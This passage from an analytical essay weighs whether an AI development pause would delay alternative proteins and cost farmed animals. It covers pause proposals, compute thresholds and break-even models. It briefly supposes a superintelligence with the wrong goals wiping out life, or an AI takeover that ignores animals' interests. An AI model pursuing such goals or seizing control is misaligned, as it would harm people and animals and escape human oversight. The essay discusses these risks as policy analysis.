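Michael Dickens, who writes about both animal welfare and AI safety, rejects attempts to estimate the speed-up because he thinks the future will be weirder than such estimates imply. He considers only two futures plausible. Either AI progress slows down, because it hits a natural limit or because people choose to stop it, or superintelligence transforms the world beyond recognition.

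Dickens points out that companies could run unlimited cheap copies of AI even if it never became more capable than a person in the top 1%. He expects that to bring nearly 100% unemployment and probably end the current political system. Some forecasts assume politics will stay the same because changes are hard to predict, but he argues that this assumption is itself a bad prediction. In his view, an honest analyst would say that the odds involving regulators, bans and consumers are too uncertain to estimate.

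He borrows an illustration from the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Living alongside AIs that think a hundred times faster than people might be like living through England's history from 1520 to 2020 in what felt like five years. If building, approval and uptake also ran a hundred times faster, the 12 years that would remain even with instant research would shrink to about six weeks. Animal cells could not grow that fast, but a superintelligence might find a way to make meat without growing them.

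The March post's author replied that institutions and tastes may be slow to change, at least for a while, because old rules persist or because people prefer a slower process that involves humans. The author agreed that most of the post's conclusions would not hold if superintelligence came soon after AGI, and said the post was meant to describe the obstacles so that readers could apply their own view of the future.

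Much of this dispute depends on how long the period between AGI and superintelligence would last. If it lasted 15 years, companies could spend most of it building plants and arguing with regulators, and the 20-year example would be a reasonable guide. If it lasted one year, the example would apply to little beyond the research. The March post is more convincing about the next few years, while AI is speeding up science and legislators are still passing bans, but Dickens is more convincing about any period in which AI outperforms people at nearly everything.

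Hazo argues that consumer tastes could remain an obstacle even if Dickens is right about politics. If people control a superintelligence that does what they want, and their tastes are like today's, many of them will want meat from real animals. AI might persuade them otherwise, but Hazo thinks it is just as likely to strengthen their preference for natural food.

Dickens favours a pause, though he doubts that factory farming would survive transformative AI, a view that resembles Reardon's. He also expects a superintelligence with the wrong goals to wipe out all life on Earth. That would end factory farming too, so a high chance that the farms disappear does not imply a good future for animals.

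### Past forecasts

Forecasts about cultivated meat have a poor record. In 2017 Animal Charity Evaluators' *When Will There Be Cost-Competitive Cultured Animal Products?* reported that leaders in the field expected some minced products to go on sale by around 2021 and match the price of ordinary meat by around 2026. Singapore approved cultivated chicken in December 2020, so the sale date was about right. The price forecast was wrong for the mass market, since even Upside's part-plant chicken matches only the price of premium organic chicken.

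Animal Charity Evaluators was sceptical at the time. It pointed out that organisations promoting cultivated products had strong incentives to be optimistic, because early dates attract press coverage and funding. It also found two outside estimates, one from an experienced tissue engineer, which suggested that the leaders' dates were too early.

Its own forecasts were for the time until more than half of the main products in each group would have at least one competitor at a similar price. Each forecast was a range with an estimated 90% chance of containing the actual time.

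| Product group | Range given in 2017 | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| Milk, egg white, gelatin and similar products | 2.5 to 30 years | About 2020 to 2047 |
| Minced beef, chicken and pork | 4 to 50 years | 2021 to 2067 |
| Whole cuts of meat and fish | 10 to 70 years | 2027 to 2087 |

These ranges have held up so far, though ranges of several decades are hard to prove wrong. They are still useful because they show that the group expected products without cells, such as milk proteins from microbes, to become competitive first and whole cuts last. Anyone arguing about a one-year pause has to account for uncertainty of several decades.

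Other forecasts were too vague to check. Animal Charity Evaluators cites a 2008 newspaper report that a research consortium "still hopes" to produce processed meat within a few years, which gives no idea of how likely that was. Journalists sometimes made forecasts sound more certain. At least four outlets turned a magazine's suggestion that people may be eating cultured turkey by 2030 into a claim that they will.

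Later reviews reached similar conclusions, including Dullaghan's *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* (2021) and *Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050* (2022). *Rethinking the future of cultured meat*, an evaluation published through The Unjournal, recommended larger panels with a mix of expertise and questions with clearly stated assumptions. It also advised forecasters to specify the species and how much of a mixed product must be cultivated. Without such rules, judges could disagree about whether Upside's chicken fulfilled the 2017 forecast.

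This record is a good reason to add years to any date a company or its investors offer. It is weaker evidence about AI's effect, because the leaders making forecasts in 2017 were not considering AI as capable as today's. Someone who expects AI to transform research can reasonably argue that progress will be different this time, but they still need separate reasons to expect faster building, approval and uptake.

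## Which AI work a pause would stop

Step 4 of the argument against a pause is that a pause would stop the AI progress that protein researchers rely on. Whether this is true depends on what the law forbids. The more detailed proposals limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Most specialised biological models, which learn from biological data for tasks such as protein design, need far less training compute than chatbots. But a few of the largest are close to the strictest proposed limit.

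### What the proposals would forbid

The mildest text is the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement sets no compute limit, and the Future of Life Institute's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, favorably describes AI tools that could help solve pressing problems. Companies could therefore keep training better language and protein models until somebody judged that the next one might be superintelligent. Because nobody knows where that point is, people can easily agree to the statement, but lawmakers would struggle to turn it into law.

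PauseAI's demands are more specific. PauseAI (2024) asked governments to stop the training of general models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, unless their safety could be guaranteed. A later version, PauseAI (2025), covers any general model that meets one of three conditions:

- it has more than 10¹² parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns
- its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations
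- its expected score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, is above 86%.

The test-score limit is now the strictest of the three. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, scores above 86% although its training took only about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Both versions exempt narrow AI, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. Protein design is also narrow in this sense. However, PauseAI also wants an international agency to approve new training runs above a certain size, perhaps a billion parameters, and that clause is not limited to general models. Holly Elmore of PauseAI said that narrow AI was not the target, but she would not say the group was "committed to exempting other areas" (Future of Life Institute Podcast, *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*). More recently, PauseAI has described its public demand as a pause on advanced general-purpose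 AI.

In September 2026 Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI. The bill's summary defines advanced AI as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress.

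The permanent ban could matter more for animals than the pause. In a one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as including any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would cover AGI. News reports on the bill, however, describe only systems that exceed human performance. If the ban also covers systems that match it, it might permanently outlaw an AI that could do a good protein scientist's job, provided the AI could also do most other intellectual work.

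An earlier Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed safeguards on AI. A draft from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office defines the centres it covers partly by whether they develop or run AI models at scale, which could include a centre built for protein models. Nobody would lose tools they already had, but computing time could become scarcer, and protein laboratories would have to compete for it with chatbot companies.

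The strictest proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to prevent superintelligence until it is safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training any new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to show inspectors its code and data and get written approval from both the American and the Chinese side. Below 10²², anyone could train a model without approval. Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

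These caps apply to every kind of AI. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They cap operations instead because those are fairly easy to count. The treaty's technical body could grant exceptions, even above 10²⁴ operations, for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other uses it considered safe. Either the United States or China could veto an exception.

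| Proposal | What it would stop | Threshold | Duration | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence Statement | Development of superintelligence | None | Until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Anything short of superintelligence |
| PauseAI | Training of general models | 10²⁵ operations, 10¹² parameters or 86% on MMLU | Until developers can guarantee safety | Narrow AI |
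| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence and work on advanced AI | 10²⁵ operations for the pause | Permanent for superintelligence; otherwise until the department has staff and rules | Systems below the threshold, unless they have banned capabilities |
| Data centre bill | New AI data centres | Operation at scale | Until Congress passes safeguards | Existing centres |
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs of any kind, and some AI research | 10²⁴ operations for new models, 10²³ for further training of old ones | Possibly decades | Medical and other uses, case by case |

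### Which protein tools the limits would catch

Most programs that protein researchers use require far less computation than these limits allow. A desktop computer that performs ten trillion operations a second would take about 32 years to perform 10²² operations. The program that Cosenza and colleagues used to choose growth media on a desktop would therefore need no approval, even under the draft treaty. A small company could do much more. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

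The largest biological models are a different matter. EvolutionaryScale, the company that built the protein model ESM3 in 2024, put its training at just over 10²⁴ operations. For Evo 2, a DNA model from 2025, a common rule of thumb gives an estimate. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each unit of data, and the largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion DNA letters:

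6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

Under the draft treaty, a laboratory that wanted to train a new model at the scale of ESM3 or Evo 2 would need an exception. ESM3 only just exceeds the treaty's limit, so a slightly shorter training run would have needed only the inspectors' approval and might have produced a model almost as good. Both models are well below the 10²⁵ limit, ESM3 at about a tenth of it and Evo 2 at about a fifth. But a successor with twice Evo 2's parameters and two and a half times its data would exceed that limit too. PauseAI's exemption for narrow AI should protect such a model from the ban on training, though it might still need the agency's approval.

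The treaty would let researchers keep using and adapting ESM3 and Evo 2, which already exist. If a company trained the largest ESM3, with 98 billion parameters, on the 513 melting temperatures that Ng and colleagues published, one pass through the data would take about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, assuming each protein is about 200 amino acids long. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of the level at which inspectors would get involved. Food companies have so little data that a compute cap would rarely affect them directly.

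An exception for large biological models also seems likely. Medical technology is one of the treaty's examples, and drug companies and food companies can use the same protein models. If inspectors approved a large model for designing medicines, its owner could license it for redesigning growth factors. But a laboratory might be afraid to ask for approval. Under the treaty, the coalition would presume that anyone who trained a model above the limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* adds that countries could use sanctions and, as a last resort, military force against facilities trying to build it.

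The Sanders and Casar bill could also affect biological models. It would ban systems with certain "precursor" abilities, such as helping someone design a biological weapon, Roll Call reported. A program that can design a useful protein might also help to design a toxin, so a regulator could apply the ban to specialised models. A small model could then be illegal while a much larger one was allowed. For safety, Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data, but that might not satisfy a regulator. Governments may restrict such models to prevent biological attacks even without a pause on general AI, so a pause would not be responsible for all of the lost research.

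A pause would most clearly delay future general models, so protein researchers would have to wait for AI that is better at reading papers, planning experiments and eventually running a laboratory. They would keep most of the AI they have now, because none of the proposals would withdraw all existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models above the 10²⁴ line already existed in mid-2025, and they accept that governments could not stop people from using the openly released ones. The Sanders and Casar bill is the least certain case, since its ban on dangerous abilities could force changes to models already on sale.

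### How much delay a year of pause would cause

The earlier formula for the pass-through, 1 − 1/r, is too pessimistic because it assumes that a pause removes all of AI's help, when researchers would keep some. Let s₀ be the speed of research with the tools that stay available during a pause, and s₁ the speed with the tools that researchers would otherwise have had, both as multiples of the speed without AI.

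During a pause of d years, researchers do as much work as they would do in d × s₀ years without AI. With the better tools, that work would have taken them only d × s₀ / s₁ years. The delay is the difference:

d − d × s₀ / s₁ = d(1 − s₀ / s₁).

If the remaining tools make research 1.5 times as fast and the better ones would have made it three times as fast, a one-year pause delays research by half a year, a pass-through of 0.5. No one has measured either speed for alternative proteins as a whole, so the figures below only show how much the answer depends on these speeds.

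| Speed with remaining tools | Speed without a pause | Delay from a one-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 3 weeks |
| 2.5 | 3 | 2 months |
| 2 | 3 | 4 months |
| 1.5 | 3 | 6 months |
| 1.5 | 10 | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 100 | Nearly 12 months |

The speed of research during a pause, s₀, depends on which AI work the pause stops. Suppose AI would have tripled the speed of research, and specialised models alone would have made it 2.5 times as fast. A pause that exempts those models then delays research by two months for each year it lasts, while one that freezes every tool and holds the speed at 1.5 delays it by six. Companies can also raise s₀ during a pause by making better use of existing tools, and Moulange and McAuliffe found that cultivated meat companies have plenty of room to do so.

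AI would improve gradually, which makes s₁ harder to choose. Suppose the research would take eight years without AI. AI makes it 1.5 times as fast today, and that multiple rises by 0.5 each year. Without a pause, the research takes 3.4 years, and the multiple reaches 3.2 by the end. If a one-year pause pushes every later improvement back by a year, the research takes 3.9 years. The delay is again about half a year, because it depends on how fast research would have been going near the end.

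If AI companies caught up as soon as the pause ended, the delay in this example would be only about four weeks. Some critics of a pause expect them to catch up quickly because chips and better algorithms would accumulate during it, which they call an overhang. Elmore told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that the worry was overblown, since manufacturers would make fewer chips if nobody was buying them and engineers would take other jobs. Opponents of a pause can't consistently argue both that it would add little safety because companies would catch up at once and that it would do animals much harm. If companies took longer to catch up, a pause could harm animals more, but it would also give safety researchers the time that pause advocates want.

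The delay from a long pause is limited here too, provided people can finish the research with the tools they have. Eight years of unaided work takes 5.3 years at 1.5 times the normal speed and 2.7 years at three times, so even a 20-year treaty would delay the research by only the difference between the two, about 2.7 years. This result is better for pause advocates than the one-year figure suggests, because the draft treaty could last for decades.

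A pause would delay the product even less if something other than research is holding it up. Suppose scientists would have a good process ready two years before investors were willing to pay for factories. A one-year pause that delayed the science by six months would not delay the product. A six-year pause could delay the science by three years, and the product by one. The same is true if companies are waiting for a state to lift a ban or for shoppers to change their minds. But if better AI would also have helped to build the factories or win the approvals, a pause would slow those stages too.

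The pass-through rises to one if only superintelligence could solve the problem. Each year of pause would then delay the solution by a year, however long the pause lasted, and under a permanent ban on superintelligence the problem would never be solved.

How much a pause would delay alternative proteins depends on the product. Microbes already make animal proteins, and conventional beef is fairly expensive, so ordinary research may be enough to make microbial proteins and cultivated beef competitive. Cultivated chicken is harder, because the cells in Humbird's analysis would cost far more than chicken feed even if growth medium were free and output doubled. Closing that gap might take robots that build factories very cheaply, or a way of making meat that nobody has thought of. A pause could therefore delay cultivated chicken the most, which would weaken the case for a pause, because replacing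 chicken would spare far more animals than replacing beef.

### Two interruptions in 2026

OpenAI's halt in 2026 shows why it matters whether a pause stops training or use. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*, but it did not withdraw the models customers were already using. Even if the halt delayed OpenAI's later models by the full 11 days, it would have delayed protein research by between five and six days, assuming research speeds of 1.5 with the existing models and 3 with the later ones. The true delay was probably much shorter, since other companies kept working and OpenAI may have made up some of the time.

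The other interruption removed tools that people were using. On June 12 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, according to an article in Lawfare. A laboratory that relied on them had to switch to other models for 19 days. If the withdrawn models had made its research 1.5 times as fast and the next best made it 1.4 times as fast, the laboratory lost about 30 hours. If it had stopped using AI altogether, it would have lost more than six days.

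Neither event restricted specialised biological models or the programs that choose growth media. Nobody appears to have measured an effect on protein research, and a few weeks would be too short to show one. The pause proposals are more like OpenAI's halt than the June withdrawal, because they mainly restrict the training of new models. A pause modelled on the withdrawal would be worse for protein researchers, because it would immediately reduce s₀ below today's level.

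## The cost of delay counted in animals

Step 6 of the argument against a pause is that the harm to animals would exceed any good the pause did. Animal advocates have published few calculations on this. Philosophers and forecasters have done more on the same question for people, and the strongest arguments for speed come from that work.

### Lives lost by waiting

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives humanity loses by settling space later than it could. If ten billion people could live around each of the ten trillion stars in our supercluster of galaxies, every second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Although losses on this scale seem to favor faster technology, Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed for anyone who wants as many happy lives as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short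 delay loses only a tiny fraction of the potential lives that extinction would. By his reckoning, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, which is 1% of a billion.

He made an exception for people with a person-affecting view, who care about those who already exist and give no weight to creating new lives. They should want speed as well as safety, because people grow old and die while they wait.

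Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, returned to that exception and built a case for speed on it. About 170,000 people die every day. The average person has roughly 40 years left, but if superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Suppose that launching it carries a risk x of killing everybody at once. Launching still raises life expectancy if

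(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%.

That figure is for a choice between launching now and never launching. If safety work makes a later launch less dangerous, waiting can be better. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + g),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and g is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. If a year's work removes a tenth of the remaining risk, g is about 0.105 and the launch should come when the risk reaches 19%. Starting from a risk of 20%, that means waiting eight months. Starting from 50%, it means waiting a little over nine years.

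Bostrom also expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He says the analysis does not by itself support any policy. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he added that it left out factors that would affect the best timing overall.

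In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that the paper ignores future generations and assumes people want only long and pleasant lives. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000, and he thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The consent objection is of little use in weighing the interests of animals, since they can't consent to a pause or a launch.

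### Barnett's case against delay

Matthew Barnett, who regularly criticizes AI pause proposals on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes Bostrom's 2003 argument for safety. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) argues that an asteroid might end intelligent life on Earth, whereas an AI that killed everyone would remain and might go on to settle the galaxy. In his view, an AI takeover would be a disaster for eight billion people but would not destroy the value of the future. He therefore thinks those eight billion lives should be weighed against the billions that AI could lengthen and improve.

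Bostrom's definition of an existential risk weakens this reply, because the definition also covers events that permanently and drastically reduce what intelligent life can achieve. An AI civilisation that contained little of value would therefore count. Barnett answers that AIs will probably be conscious and their lives will matter. If he is wrong, the 2003 argument still applies.

He also makes two arguments that don't depend on the moral worth of AIs. Nobody can predict what a policy will do over millions of years, so he thinks we should judge a pause by its effects on the next few decades. He also doubts that a pause would reduce the danger much, because aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer through use and repair rather than through long thought beforehand.

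Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. He says that nearly a billion people would die during those ten years of causes that AI might have prevented. That figure is too high, because at 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die from all causes in ten years.

His argument also bears on how much a pause would slow protein research. When a commenter suggested speeding up tools like AlphaFold while slowing language models, Barnett replied that general AI agents will do far more good than specialised tools, and that "their utility is precisely what makes them risky". If he is right, exempting specialised biological models from a pause would preserve less of the benefit than it seems to. His reason, however, is that progress depends on whole industries. He argues that more medical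 research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because nobody could yet supply liquid helium on a large scale. Cultivated meat is similarly held back by a lack of factories.

### What changes when animals count

Neither writer counts animals in the cost of delay. *Astronomical Waste* adds up human lives. The 2026 paper mentions animal suffering once, in a list of the world's current problems, but leaves it out of its equations. Barnett mentions factory farming in a 2024 post in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, but only as evidence that humans set a low standard of kindness for AIs to beat.

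Counting animals makes the potential loss from delaying AI much larger. About 62 million people die each year, and farmers slaughter about 1,370 times as many land animals. If a year's delay were equally likely to hold back cures for people and replacements for farmed animals, the loss to animals would be larger for anyone who thinks sparing one animal a life on a farm matters more than 1/1,370 as much as preventing one human death.

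Bostrom also argues in his paper that people who are old, ill or miserable have the least to lose and the most to gain from a gamble on superintelligence, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should move faster. A caged hen is about as badly off as any creature that people have power over. The strongest case for speed adds the assumptions that AI is certain to end factory farming and that nothing else would. An animal advocate who accepted these assumptions and the preceding arguments could conclude that each year of pause would harm another 85 billion animals.

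Hardly any of the animals on farms today would live long enough to benefit from faster alternative proteins. Farmed land animals live for four or five months on average, and even optimists expect cultivated chicken to take years to replace farmed chicken. On a strict person-affecting view, today's chickens therefore have almost no stake in when superintelligence arrives. Alternative proteins help by preventing future animals from being born into bad lives, so the argument against a pause depends on counting animals that do not exist yet.

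If future animals count, it is hard to justify counting only those in the next few decades. A pause's effects on the animals of 2100 count too, and there are many more years after alternative proteins arrive than years of delay. This reasoning led Bostrom to put safety first in 2003. Some people believe that it is wrong to create a miserable life but that nobody has a duty to create happy ones. They can dismiss the loss of trillions of happy future people, but on their view the suffering animals of 2100 still count.

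Bostrom finds that if doctors were about to defeat ageing without superintelligence, waiting decades longer to launch it more safely could make sense. Likewise, the more ordinary research can advance precision fermentation and plant-based meat, the less animals lose by waiting for AI.

### A simple model

A rough estimate of the number of animals a pause would cost is

cost = p × k × d × f × N.

- p is the chance that AI-driven alternatives succeed.
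- k is the pass-through.
- d is the length of the pause in years.
- f is the share of animal farming that the alternatives would displace.
- N is the number of animals killed each year.

In this example, p is 0.32, which is Hazo's estimate, and k is 0.5, the pass-through if a pause halves the speed of research. The pause lasts one year, the alternatives displace half of farming (f = 0.5), and N is 85 billion land animals. All these inputs are illustrative, and f is just a round number.

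The pause would then delay the alternatives by half a year. Replacing half of animal farming would spare 42.5 billion animals a year, so if the alternatives succeed, the delay means about 21 billion fewer animals spared. The alternatives have a 32% chance of succeeding, so the average is 6.8 billion fewer animals spared. In the other 68% of cases, the pause would make no difference to animals because the alternatives would have failed anyway.

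In this model, it doesn't matter how fast shoppers switch. If the alternatives take 20 years to win half the market, a half-year delay pushes back every stage of that growth by half a year. Over the 20 years, the lost savings add up to half a year of savings at the final level. It doesn't matter when shoppers switch either, as long as the number of farmed animals stays the same.

6.8 billion deaths is 8% of the world's yearly slaughter of farmed animals, or 29 days' worth. That is a huge number, but much less than the year of factory farming in step 5 of the plain argument.

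### How much good a pause would have to do

A pause might also help animals. It could give people time to write better laws, or prevent an AI from taking over with goals that leave no room for animals' interests. Suppose it raises by q the chance of a future that spares animals on today's scale for T years. The average benefit is q × N × T animals, so the pause is worth it when

q × N × T > p × k × d × f × N.

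N appears on both sides, so it cancels:

q > p × k × d × f / T.

With the figures above, the right-hand side is 0.08 / T. If the better future lasts 100 years, the pause does more good than harm when it raises the chance of that future by more than 0.08 percentage points, or one chance in 1,250. If it lasts only ten years, the pause has to raise the chance by more than 0.8 points.

N, the number of animals, cancels because a larger population makes the delay worse and the better future more valuable in the same proportion. The size of factory farming therefore makes the question of a pause very important but can't settle whether a pause is worth it, even though it gives the argument against a pause most of its emotional force.

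There appears to be no published estimate of q, but the risk of an AI catastrophe gives a rough way to think about it. If the risk is 10% and a year of safety work removes a tenth of it, a one-year pause cuts the risk by one percentage point. For the pause to be worthwhile for animals at T = 100, only about one in twelve of the catastrophes it prevents would have to be replaced by a future that spares animals. If the risk is 1%, the pause cuts it by 0.1 percentage points, and the required share rises to four in five.

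Barnett would refuse a ten-year pause in return for one point, but an animal advocate could accept it. With a pass-through of 0.5, the pause would delay alternative proteins by five years, and at T = 100 it would break even at 0.8 points. The trade works for the advocate only if the point is an extra chance of sparing animals, and not merely of human survival.

Long pauses can also do less harm to animals than their length suggests. If people could finish the protein research with existing tools, a 20-year pause might delay it by only about 2.7 years, as in the earlier example. The toll would be 37 billion animals, and the break-even at T = 100 would be 0.43 points. To break even, the pause would need to do only about five times as much good as a one-year pause.

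### Changing the inputs

The table gives the break-even value of q for a one-year pause, in percentage points, when one part of the example changes.

| Change | T = 100 years | T = 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| p, k and f all equal 1 | 1 | 10 |
| p falls to 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| k rises to 0.9 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| f falls to 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Farming grows by 2% a year | 0.03 | 0.7 |
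| Each later year counts for 3% less | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| The gain has a 5% chance of ending each year | 0.40 | 1.0 |

If q is 0.2 points, the pause passes easily at T = 100 with the original inputs, and it still passes if k is 0.9. It fails if the gain is fragile. At T = 10, it fails in every row except the one with f at 0.13, where it roughly breaks even. The length of the benefit therefore matters more than most of the disputes about cultivated meat. Even if p, k and f are all 1, as the plain argument assumes, a pause that improved the odds by two points for a century would be worth it.

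Both p and f may be lower than in the example. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* cites a figure of 13% for the share of today's consumers who would prefer cultivated meat, which is the source of the 0.13 in the table. The share would probably be higher if the product became cheap and familiar. *Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI* argues that if a few governments or companies control AGI, work on cultivated meat will have to compete with work on cancer and national security for use of it. A commenter there added that AI might deal with climate change through cheap clean energy, giving governments less reason to back alternative proteins.

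Advocates can also raise p themselves. *TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem* (2026) argues that they should start working now to overcome bans and obtain halal certification, since AI will do little to remove those barriers. Its guess is that a workable technical plan for cultivated meat would make later spending against factory farming 2 to 10 times as effective. If advocates used a one-year pause to raise the chance of success from 32% to just over 32.16%, and the farming displaced would otherwise have lasted another century, that increase alone would make up for the delay. But they could do much of this work without a pause, and only the extra progress due to the pause would count towards q.

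### Fish, insects and moral weights

Counting fish or insects greatly increases the estimated harm of delay, but it doesn't change the break-even point as long as the same species are counted among the animals a pause harms and the animals it helps. The same is true of moral weights. If a chicken's suffering matters a tenth as much as a cow's, that weight applies to chickens in both groups.

The cancellation fails when the two groups of animals differ. Suppose AI would replace farmed fish as well as land animals, but the better future after a pause would protect only land animals. Farms hold 31 billion land animals and 111 billion fish at any one time, so a pause would delay relief for nearly five times as many animals as the better future would protect. The break-even at T = 100 then rises from 0.08 to 0.37 points, or to only 0.11 if a fish counts for a tenth as much as a land animal. In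 the reverse case, where AI replaces only land animals and the better future protects fish too, the break-even falls below 0.02 points.

The mismatch could be bigger for shrimp, since farms kill so many of them and cultivated shrimp may be competitive early. Legislators also show little sign of protecting shrimp, with or without a pause. An advocate who gives shrimp substantial weight might therefore think that delaying AI would be unusually harmful.

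The model leaves out wild animals. *Longtermism and animals* cites estimates of up to 10¹⁵ aquatic vertebrates alive today, about 7,000 times the number of vertebrates on farms. If a pause even slightly changed how people later treat wild animals, the effect could be larger than everything above, and nobody knows whether it would be good or bad.

Growth in farming strengthens the case for a pause if the benefit lasts a long time, because the delay happens once, while a lasting improvement spares more animals each year as farming expands. At 2% annual growth, a century contains as much farming as 312 years at today's level. This assumes that farming would have continued without a pause. If it would have ended in 2060, the pause spares no animals after that.

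### How far to trust distant benefits

Barnett's distrust of long-range predictions is a serious objection to using a large T. Discounting each later year is one way to allow for it. At 3% a year, the middle rate in Bostrom's 2026 paper, a century of benefits counts as about 33 years and the break-even is 0.25 points. At 10% a year, it counts as 11 years and the break-even is 0.7 points.

However, any estimate of how a pause would harm animals also depends on distant predictions. The earlier 20-year example took more than 12 years even with research running ten times as fast. Someone who says we can't know what a pause would do for animals in 2060 should be almost as unsure what AI would do for them in 2040. Barnett's near-term argument works best for people who are ill now and might live to receive a cure. It doesn't apply to chickens that will be dead within months, before they could benefit.

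A better reason to choose a small T is that improvements may not last. A law won during a pause can be repealed, and public concern for animals can fade. Bollard is unsure whether AGI would lock anything in, good or bad, while humans remain in control. If a gain with no fixed end has a 5% chance of being lost each year, it lasts 20 years on average, which puts the break-even at 0.4 points. Much of the case for a pause therefore depends on lock-in, the possibility that decisions made around the arrival of superintelligence will be very hard to change afterwards.

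### If a pause makes things worse

If q is zero, no value of T can justify a pause. Barnett thinks a delay would do very little for safety, and if it also did nothing for animals, the 6.8 billion would be a pure loss. If q is negative, a longer T makes the pause look worse.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms that accumulate during a pause might cause a sudden jump in capability when it ends. An early pause that seemed pointless could also make people unwilling to agree to another later. He thinks these dangers are smaller when a leading company uses its head start to take extra precautions than when governments impose a moratorium.

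A temporary pause could also become permanent. Suppose the chance of that is 1%, and that alternative proteins could have succeeded only with superintelligence. A permanent pause would then eliminate a 32% chance of displacing half of farming. Over a century, the expected toll is 13.6 billion animals, twice that of the one-year delay itself. This may be the strongest animal-based objection to a badly designed pause, and a fixed end date or an exemption for food research would answer much of it.

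A pause could succeed and leave animals worse off. According to a debate summary in *AGI & Animals Symposium (Thursday 5-7pm UK)* (2026), Jim Buhler argued that there is no good reason to assume AI safety work helps animals, because saving humans preserves factory farming. Suppose a pause lowers by one percentage point the risk of an AI takeover that would have killed both people and farm animals. By Hazo's estimate, people would still get most of their meat from animals in 68% of the futures saved. If farming continued at today's level for a century in those futures, the pause would add 58 billion farmed animal deaths on average.

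Few people would judge an AI takeover only by its effect on farm animals. The same one-point cut in takeover risk also saves 80 million human lives on average, along with any later generations, so someone who counts both people and animals has to decide how to weigh one person against about 720 farm animals. The 58 billion figure also assumes that people who kept control would keep farming at today's level for a hundred years. If they would instead phase it out within a few decades, q could easily be positive, and a pause would need to improve the odds only slightly to make up for the harm of the delay.

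## Why some animal advocates favour a pause

In a comment on his own post, *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That* (2026), Michael Dickens wrote that campaigning for an AI pause may be the best thing animal advocates can do, though he wasn't very confident. He doubts that ordinary politics would survive AGI, and argues that animal advocates will probably have no power after AGI and certainly none after superintelligence. He also argues that nobody can yet tell whether either would be good for animals, and that a pause would give people time to work out how to make them so. His argument doesn't depend on how soon cultivated meat becomes cheap.

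Dickens calls this an argument from conservatism rather than expected value. An expected-value argument weighs each outcome by its probability, as the break-even calculation did. Under the conservative argument, which requires no probabilities, people should put off a change while they still can if it may be permanent and nobody knows whether it would help or harm.

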